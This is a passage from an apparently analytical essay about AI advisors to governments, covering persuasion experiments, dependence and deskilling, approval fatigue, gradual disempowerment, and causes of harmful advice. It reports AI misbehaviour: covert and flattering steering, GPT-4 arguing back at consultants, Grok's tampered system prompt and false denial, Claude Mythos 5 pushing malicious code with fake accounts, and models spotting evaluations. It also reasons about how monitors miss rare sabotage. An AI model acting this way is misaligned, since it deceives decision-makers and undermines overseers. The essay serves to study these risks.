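Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than other users to rate their chatbot as biased and as trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, although during the eight weeks they trusted and used it about as much as the others did. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much effect, and that users and regulators could then catch it more easily.

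But people who notice persuasion may still give in to it. Participants saw the overt chatbot as 1.55 standard deviations more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that discussed the autumn, yet it had ten times the effect of the covert one. They could see which way it was pushing them but apparently did not allow for it enough.

A more explicit warning can help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. A more specific version also told them which answer the chatbot was instructed to make them accept. An office could put the general warning on every AI briefing, though readers might then discount honest advice as well. It could give the specific warning only if it knew which way the advisor leaned, and nobody knows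 that about a misaligned advisor.

### Changing a view and getting a signature

A decision-maker's opinions and actions can change independently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could change either in 14,779 British adults. The chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

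Chatbot conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, though with so few combinations and strategies, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

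Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined every technique, including helping people plan exactly how they would act and asking for small commitments before larger ones. These differences between strategies are small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

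The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who already had. An AI advisor may therefore not need to convert a minister who opposes its preferred option. It could find a proposal that suits it among those she already favours but has put off, and press her to sign. Her opinions would change little, so studies that measure only attitudes could miss this kind of influence. However, signing an order is a much bigger commitment than signing a petition, and a reluctant minister may have good reasons for waiting.

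### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind studied cases in which a user seeks advice from an advisor that secretly favours one answer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two health supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

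Some participants discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency, and the other was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group instead read cards whose arguments favoured one side. Because the cards were also slanted, the comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided reading. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios, show what share of the people who started on the other side switched.

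| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal, told not to deceive | AI with a hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, the AI instructed not to deceive did almost as well as the manipulative one, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the policy conversations, another AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the manipulative version's messages, compared with 8.8% of the other's. Some of these tactics may have backfired, since conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to persuade people. A ministry that screened its AI advisor's messages for manipulation would catch the manipulative version but might leave most of the influence intact.

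The exception was health, where the AI told not to deceive did no better than the cards, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it less engaging, and the health cards were also unusually convincing. Their results varied a good deal between India and the other two countries. They recommend testing a system in the setting where people will use it, which for an AI that advises government would mean testing it on officials.

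### Consultants who argued back

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, suggests that asking hard questions, which often exposes a weak case when the adviser is human, may work badly with a chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts and classified the model's replies.

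When the consultants questioned its answer, the model first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it also appealed to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says that it also flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested. Similar behaviour gave AI its lead over the debaters, but here nobody had told the model to persuade.

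Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. Defending a position under questioning is reasonable if the position is sound, and a model that dropped every answer at the first challenge would be no use as an advisor. Counting rhetorical tactics also can't show whether they worked. Still, BCG's own experiment with generative AI led it to warn that the tool's persuasiveness makes it hard to see when the tool is unsuited to a task.

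The study's practical point holds despite these objections. A minister who asks her advisor "Are you sure?" will get more argument, and even a good argument is weak evidence that the original answer was right. She would learn more from a source outside the conversation, such as the trial report or an official who has read it.

### From survey participants to ministers

In no known trial has an AI tried to persuade serving ministers, senior officials or company executives. The closest groups studied are the analysts in the Greenfields trial and the consultants, and neither group made the final decision in a real case. Any claim about senior decision-makers is therefore an inference from these groups, and some of the differences between them would make senior decision-makers easier to persuade, while others would make them harder to persuade.

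The clearest difference is that a minister raises the topic herself, asking about the screening programme because she has to decide on it. The advisor therefore doesn't have to steer her onto the subject, which is where the covert chatbot failed. It can discuss the programme with her at length, while she is paying full attention, just before she acts. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would then protect her very little, because the effect only has to last until she signs. Fading would matter more for a policy that needs her support through a year of negotiations, although the advisor could also talk to her again during that year. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

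Senior decision-makers usually know more about their subject than most people do. In the experiments on British policies, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, which suggests that knowledge narrows the lead but does not remove it. But the participants were members of the public, and knowing more in this sense is quite different from having run hospitals for twenty years. A newly appointed health minister might be closer in knowledge to the public than to her own officials.

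Whether a shift in opinion changes a minister's decision also depends on where she starts. Suppose her support for a proposal runs from 0 to 100 and she approves anything above 50. The AI's average push of 13 points changes her decision only if she starts between 37 and 50. If she is equally likely to start anywhere on the scale, that happens 13% of the time. A minister with firm convictions will start outside that range on most questions she cares about, but she may start near the middle on an unfamiliar technical choice.

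In all these experiments, only one side made its case, whereas a minister also hears from rival departments and her own staff. Her staff protect her only if they have not formed their views with the same AI advisor. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that when both sides of a contest use AI, whoever builds the systems could tilt the result by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. They also caution that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so AI's lead over human persuaders may not extend to a colleague the minister has trusted for years.

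A person about to commit billions also has more reason to check advice than participants who risked a pound or an email address. However, rewards and feedback reduced overreliance in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment without eliminating it. High stakes also give a misaligned advisor more reason to persuade, since it would gain far more from influencing one minister than a thousand survey participants.

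Velez and colleagues place some hope in outside scrutiny. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions over time and see whether its answers become more slanted. A minister's confidential conversations would be much harder to audit, and an advisor that slanted its advice only on her most important decisions would leave few examples to find. Velez and colleagues also identify a commercial check, since users who sense bias may move to a competitor. But a minister whose department has organised its work around one advisor could not switch as quickly as a member of the public.

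## Dependence and the cost of refusing advice

*Dependence* is a state in which a decision-maker can no longer decide well, or at all, without an advisor. A minister who depends on an AI advisor keeps her full formal authority and can always reject its advice, but the worse she would decide without it, the more she risks by refusing.

Suppose a minister's department gets 80 of every 100 decisions right on its own and 90 with the advisor. If she drops the advisor because she suspects a harmful bias, she loses ten good decisions in every hundred. Over the next few years the department cuts so many analysts that it would get only 55 right alone. She would now lose 35 good decisions by dropping the advisor, although it is no better than before. The advisor could also get much worse before she had reason to drop it. If the department got only 70 right with the advisor, it would have done better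 without it before the cuts, but would still do better with it now.

Four things can make it hard for a decision-maker to refuse an AI's advice: there are more decisions than people can review, people lose the skill to decide without the AI, other sources of advice disappear, and rivals approve everything their AI recommends.

### More decisions than people can review

Suppose an AI advisor sends an official 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, on matters such as permits, payments and inspections. She has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check 24 of them, or 6%. Checking all 400 would take 17 full-time reviewers.

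If four of the 400 recommendations are harmful and she picks the 24 she checks at random, there is a 78% chance that she checks none of the harmful ones. She could refuse everything she hasn't checked, but she would then reject about 372 sound recommendations to stop about four harmful ones. That makes sense only if one harmful recommendation does more damage than 99 sound ones do good. She would do better to check the 24 that matter most, provided someone other than the advisor decides which those are.

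Software developers already face a similar load. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users approve requests with less and less attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of requests.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, a software site, reports that people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They caught roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

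Users seem to read Claude Code's plans more carefully than its individual requests, since Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. An official might therefore do better to review ten policies than 400 cases, though she would still miss harmful recommendations that look ordinary.

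Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow its plan, judge each request as an expert would and foresee the consequences, while trying to get her own work done. They also describe a possible feedback loop, because developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train a system. If tired reviewers approve output that is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more output like it, and later reviewers will find even less to make them stop and think.

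This position paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure the loop. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but are expected to authorise an agent's actions. An AI advisor falls between the two, but an official with 72 seconds per recommendation is much closer to authorising than to evaluating.

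### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers factory operators who monitor an automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet he needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has gone wrong. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening.

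Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. She also thought part of the monitor's job was impossible. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the human has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene.

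The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 done without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

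The study was observational and used existing records, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they found. Doctors may have been more rushed in the later period, when the study's totals imply that they performed at least 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

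*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians, and a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no real change between this group's first and last rates.

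The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial's margin of error also allows for a drop of about five points among them. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use, and those already good at it improved. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal", although three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

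All of these doctors had learned to examine patients without AI. If a ministry stops using its AI advisor, its experienced analysts may recover their old habits fairly quickly, but it can't expect the same of analysts who never learned to work without one.

### Loss of other sources

Even a skilled minister needs a source of facts. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could check faulty scores against callers' reports and county records. If an agency lets its advisor take the calls and summarise the records, its staff may have nothing to check the advisor's account against.

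Other sources of advice may start to disappear before AI is ready to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to take over health economics, fewer will train as health economists, and a ministry that expects the same will leave posts empty. The resulting shortage makes the ministry depend on AI even if the AI turns out worse than expected.

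The loss is easy to miss while the advisor works well, and it is slow to repair. A department can cancel a software contract in a day but may need years to replace a team that knew which hospitals' figures to distrust. The evidence for this process is the weakest of the four, because Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives but do not measure how many analysts or records any institution has lost.

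### Competitors who approve everything

A company that checks its advisor's work carefully may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to push companies to hand more authority to AI, and they expect governments to face similar pressure in defence, diplomacy and economic planning.

Claude Code again provides some evidence. In its auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals in place of the user. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes than other customers. The comparison is not an experiment, and the teams that adopted auto mode may already have been faster.

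Anthropic also says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. These customers may therefore have given up little protection, because people were catching so few dangerous commands. This makes human approval harder to defend, since a heavy workload makes reviewers less effective and their poor record is then a good reason to end human review.

The pressure to decide quickly varies. A trading firm can lose a deal by taking an hour longer than its rival. A health minister deciding whether to approve a screening programme has no rival competing for the same patients, so she can usually take another month. A general who expects the enemy to act within minutes has much less freedom to wait.

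### Dependence in everyday use

Serious harm seems to be rare in ordinary conversations with AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. This is rarely visible directly in a transcript, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it.

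The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of all kinds together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health and less than 1% on software. Users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

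The study rated reliance separately, on a scale from treating AI as one tool among many to being unable to function without it. Conversations that showed more reliance more often had the potential to disempower users. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential better ratings than average, so an office could not use staff satisfaction as a dependable way to detect a problem.

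These figures are weak evidence about whether institutions depend on AI, because the researchers looked at single conversations and dependence can develop over months. A ministry that had lost the ability to make its own forecasts might send the advisor only polite, factual requests, which the classifier would not flag.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that dependence could spread through a whole society and become permanent. Their argument has six steps:

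1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. If AI does more of this work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
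5. Problems in one system spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded mainly by oil. Soldiers may refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might remove that risk. Politicians in this scenario still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law says.

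The argument does not depend on the AI advisor being misaligned, because competition and convenience can weaken people's control even if every system does what its users ask.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the problem and leave out organised resistance. People who see their jobs or influence disappearing may protest, form political movements or demand restrictions. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the book *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they fear that governments with advanced AI could stop protests before they had any effect. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think that a smooth loss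 of human power is less likely, but not that the outcome will be safe, since he also expects serious social conflict.

### Experts nobody can check

People and institutions have always depended on experts whose work they can't check. Patients depend on surgeons, and the political masters Weber described depended on their officials. Sharma and colleagues accept that neither deference nor lost skill is necessarily disempowering. A doctor greatly influences what patients believe and which treatments they can get, but medical training and ethics are supposed to make the doctor use that influence for the patients' benefit. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars loses little if he has GPS.

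Chin and colleagues add that a person can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A minister who doesn't understand how a forecast works can still decide whether the country should have a screening programme and how much to spend on it. But lower-level choices can determine higher-level ones, as they seem to have done in the Greenfields trial. Patients can trust surgeons partly because other surgeons, trained elsewhere, can examine their work. Comparing AI advisors to surgeons is not reassuring until the advisors' work can be independently checked in a similar way.

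Dependence is also easier to reverse if an office maintains its alternatives. In the department example, suppose staff decide a tenth of all cases without the advisor. They get 80% of those right where the advisor would have got 90%, so the department loses one good decision in every hundred. If this practice keeps their unaided accuracy at 80% when it would otherwise have fallen to 55%, the department will make far fewer mistakes if the minister drops a bad advisor. However, the practice loses more good decisions as the advisor improves, and a department under pressure to save money may consider only that loss.

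AI can also make a leader less dependent on her officials and on any one advisor, though it makes her more dependent on AI. A minister with an AI advisor can get a second analysis of her officials' paper within minutes, or have it summarise evidence in languages that none of them read. The classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did, so AI could also help with the 400 recommendations.

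### One system or AI in general

Dependence on one AI system and dependence on AI in general need different remedies. The table shows how an office would fare if its main advisor became unreliable, and if every leading AI system had the same fault.

| What the office has kept | Its main advisor is unreliable | All leading AI systems share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Its own analysts and records | Works more slowly | Works more slowly |
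| A second AI supplier, but no analysts | Switches to the second supplier | Has no sound advice |
| One AI supplier and no analysts | Has no sound advice until it finds another supplier | Has no sound advice |

Dependence on one AI system is a familiar problem, similar to dependence on a single supplier. An office can reduce this dependence by keeping its records in a form that other systems can read and by testing a replacement before it needs one. A minister who distrusts her AI advisor can then switch without stopping the department's work.

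A second supplier does not help if the staff have forgotten how to do the work, or if similar training has given both systems similar defaults. If the systems disagree, an office with no analysts may be unable to tell which is right. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with this wider dependence on AI, rather than dependence on one supplier. In their scenario, laws become so complex that citizens need AI to understand them, and a citizen who could choose among five AI lawyers would still need one of them to understand the law.

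## Why an AI advisor might lean towards a harmful choice

A department that can't manage without its AI advisor will still decide well if the advice is good. Influence and dependence are dangerous only if the advisor leans towards a harmful option, which is premise 3 of the argument against relying on formal authority. This lean can come from ordinary error, a default acquired in training, people who instruct or tamper with the system, or misaligned aims that the system pursues strategically.

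| Cause | Who chose the direction | How consistent the lean is | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Nobody | Scattered, unless one fault affects many cases | Wrong or missing facts that somebody can check |
| Default from training | Nobody deliberately; with flattery, the user | The same in every copy; flattery varies with the user | The same preference in repeated runs; with flattery, answers that follow the user's stated view |
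| Instructions or tampering | An operator, insider or attacker | As steady as the instruction | A line in the prompt or a log, or nothing readable if the change is in the weights |
| Misaligned aims | The system itself | Appears only where it pays and nobody can check | Perhaps none before the harm |

Any of these causes could produce the same bad recommendation, so a minister who sees only the advice can't tell which one did. Specialists may not be able to tell either. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame with AI players and two nuclear-armed countries that have a long-standing border dispute, and say they don't know where the escalation comes from. A tendency to escalate could come from the wars in a model's training text, the wording of the scenario or an instruction to play a tough leader, and each would need a different remedy.

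### Errors that point one way

An unintended error can still push an AI advisor's recommendations in the same direction every time. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment in the last week before Japan's February 2026 general election. Researchers gave five major AI models from three companies a range of voter profiles and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning policy positions.

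*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* attributes the models' lean towards a harmful choice to the sources they could reach, explaining that news sites block the programs that collect text for AI companies, while campaign sites stay open.

An AI advisor to a health minister could lean towards a harmful choice because of which sources it can read. If a scanner manufacturer publishes its studies freely and the critical reviews are behind a paywall, all of the advisor's briefings on screening will lean towards buying scanners. Anyone who checks which sources the system could open can find this fault, and a few journal subscriptions might fix it.

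### Defaults and flattery

Training also gives models preferences that nobody chose as a policy, so whether those preferences cause harm is largely a matter of luck. One example is the uninstructed agent's preference for five options in the Greenfields task, which it picked in 91% of runs.

Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, makes a model lean by default towards whatever the user already favours. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that other developers face the same pressure.

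TechTarget warns that an agreeable chatbot can take a chief executive's initial preference, find arguments for it, resolve the inconsistencies and return it as a polished recommendation. The site cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human-resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears the same for heads of government, with AI "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The harm comes mainly when a president mistakes her own opinion, repeated by the AI, for independent advice.

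In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) ask whether it helps users to know that an AI flatters them. Their model has an AI that knows more than its user and whose goals include both accuracy and how well off the user believes she is. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, this gives the AI a reason to bias its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the bias can correct for its predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an accurate advisor. Users who underestimate it treat the AI's agreement as better evidence for their views than it is.

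Suppose a minister is considering 100 proposed programmes and hopes they are all good, but only half are. An accurate advisor would recommend the 50 good ones, while a flattering advisor would also recommend 25 of the poor ones. If the minister knows how often the flattering advisor recommends poor programmes, she will correctly treat each recommendation as 67% reliable, but she still can't tell which 25 of the 75 are poor. If she doesn't know, she will approve all 75 and believe that each is good.

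Flattery can't easily move a leader towards an option she dislikes, so it is little use to anyone who wants a particular outcome. It does the most damage when her first instinct is bad, because a person might have objected. An office can test for flattery by having two officials ask the same question, one as a supporter of the proposal and one as an opponent. If the advisor agrees with both, its answer depends on who is asking.

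### The Grok episode

In May 2025, somebody deliberately changed what Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told people on the social network X. Grok works under a *system prompt*, a text that the operator places ahead of every conversation. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone made "an unauthorized modification" to this prompt on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

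For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, including when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. When another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to the genocide claim, citing the anti-apartheid chant "kill the Boer", according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*.

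SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. According to eWeek, Grok later denied to CNBC that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. A chatbot's account of its instructions is therefore poor evidence of what they are.

xAI said that the change violated its policies and that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk, who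 was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, but xAI did not publicly identify who made the change.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. In July the company removed another directive after Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who tampers with a prompt may therefore get a different lean from the one they intended.

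People noticed the May change quickly because Grok raised the subject in unrelated public conversations. An instruction that applied only when a user asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, like the hidden instructions in the Greenfields trial. A ministry's conversations with an AI would also be confidential, so large numbers of strangers couldn't compare its answers as they did Grok's.

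Some operators openly choose which way their AI's advice leans. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) discusses plans in Ohio, Virginia and the US Congress to use AI for large-scale revisions of legal codes. Supporters of these projects say explicitly that they want deregulation, though the same technology could be used just to remove outdated rules, as people have done by hand in Ireland. An elected government is entitled to that aim, but there is a problem if a legislator votes on the AI's list of "redundant" rules believing that the list is neutral.

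### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the risk that an executive or another insider at an AI company might train a model to serve that person secretly while it appears to follow the law and its users' instructions. This loyalty would be much harder to find than an instruction in a system prompt, which an auditor can read and an operator can delete. If governments and armed forces adopted the model, the insider would have influence in all of them. A model that helped to build its successors might also pass the loyalty on.

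A model with a hidden loyalty could give excellent advice on hospitals and roads for years and slant only the few decisions that matter to the person it is secretly loyal to. Its record would look the same as an honest advisor's, as in Sobel's theory of credibility. Davidson and colleagues warn that insiders could build such a loyalty into a model, but they do not document a case in which anyone has done so.

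Anthropic considers the danger small for its own models, for two reasons summarised in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. It would be hard to insert a capable backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) without detection, and few people would have a motive to engineer catastrophic harm, because people mostly follow their own interests. The commentary calls this argument unsatisfying.

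Lack of motive is the weaker of the two reasons for reassurance when an AI advises governments, because few people would gain from a catastrophe but many would gain from controlling what a president hears. The technical difficulty is more reassuring, although it protects less against senior staff who run the training and monitoring.

### Misaligned aims

A misaligned advisor might bias a decision without any person wanting it to. Anthropic's risk reports treat this as a specific danger.

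In February 2026, Anthropic listed decision sabotage within major governments as one of eight pathways to serious harm, and the August report keeps it on the list.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would reveal misbehaviour. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

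Anthropic's overall risk rating has nevertheless risen during the year. In April, the company called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the rating was "low" by August. These ratings concern catastrophic outcomes, so they would not cover a model that quietly steered a ministry towards a wasteful programme. The April assessment also excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse.

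Outside scrutiny of the August rating was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing.

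Part of Anthropic's case is that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, which gives monitors several chances to catch it. If they have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they will catch at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time. But an advisor that slants a single briefing before a war gives them only one chance, and they will miss that attempt 80% of the time. The argument is therefore weakest for rare decisions with large, irreversible effects.

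During a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 pressed a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and other incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's tests and behaviour, had already reported both problems.

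On that diagnosis, the model was trying too hard to finish its assignment and had no secret plan. The same tendency could still corrupt advice. If an official tells an AI advisor to get a paper approved by Friday, the advisor has a reason to leave out anything that might delay the minister's approval, even though the official didn't ask it to be dishonest.

### The case against expecting strategic steering

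Sceptics can point to the lack of much evidence of strategic steering outside tests, and Sharma and colleagues found few signs of serious harm in ordinary conversations. Developers also train models to be honest, and in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the models revealed more than a self-interested advisor should. Errors, defaults and careless instructions explain the known cases of bad advice without any hidden aim.

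A lack of evidence that a model covertly steers its users is reassuring only to the extent that monitoring would have detected it. Suppose we initially put the chance that a model does this at 5%, and monitoring then finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.5% if monitoring would catch such a model 90% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would catch it 20% of the time. This is why *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* treats the claim about covert capabilities as the most important in Anthropic's report.

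Honesty training has a similar limit. It should make false statements rarer, but the Greenfields agents steered experts while instructed to argue honestly. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they realised they were being evaluated. If they realised it, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a ministry.

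### One lean in many offices

A shared model can create a false consensus among ministries, just as it can among analysts. The ministries' agreement is then much weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose five offices each ask an AI advisor whether a programme is worth funding. Each advisor is right 80% of the time, and the programme is equally likely to be good or bad. If the advisors' errors are independent and all five recommend funding, the probability that the programme is good is 99.9%. If all five offices use one model that always gives the same answer, the probability is only 80%, because the other four recommendations add no information to the first.

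Even a small chance of a shared answer makes a large difference. Let c be the probability that all five offices simply receive the same answer, with independent answers otherwise. Five recommendations to fund are then more likely for a good programme than for a bad one by a factor of

[0.8c + 0.8⁵(1 − c)] / [0.2c + 0.2⁵(1 − c)].

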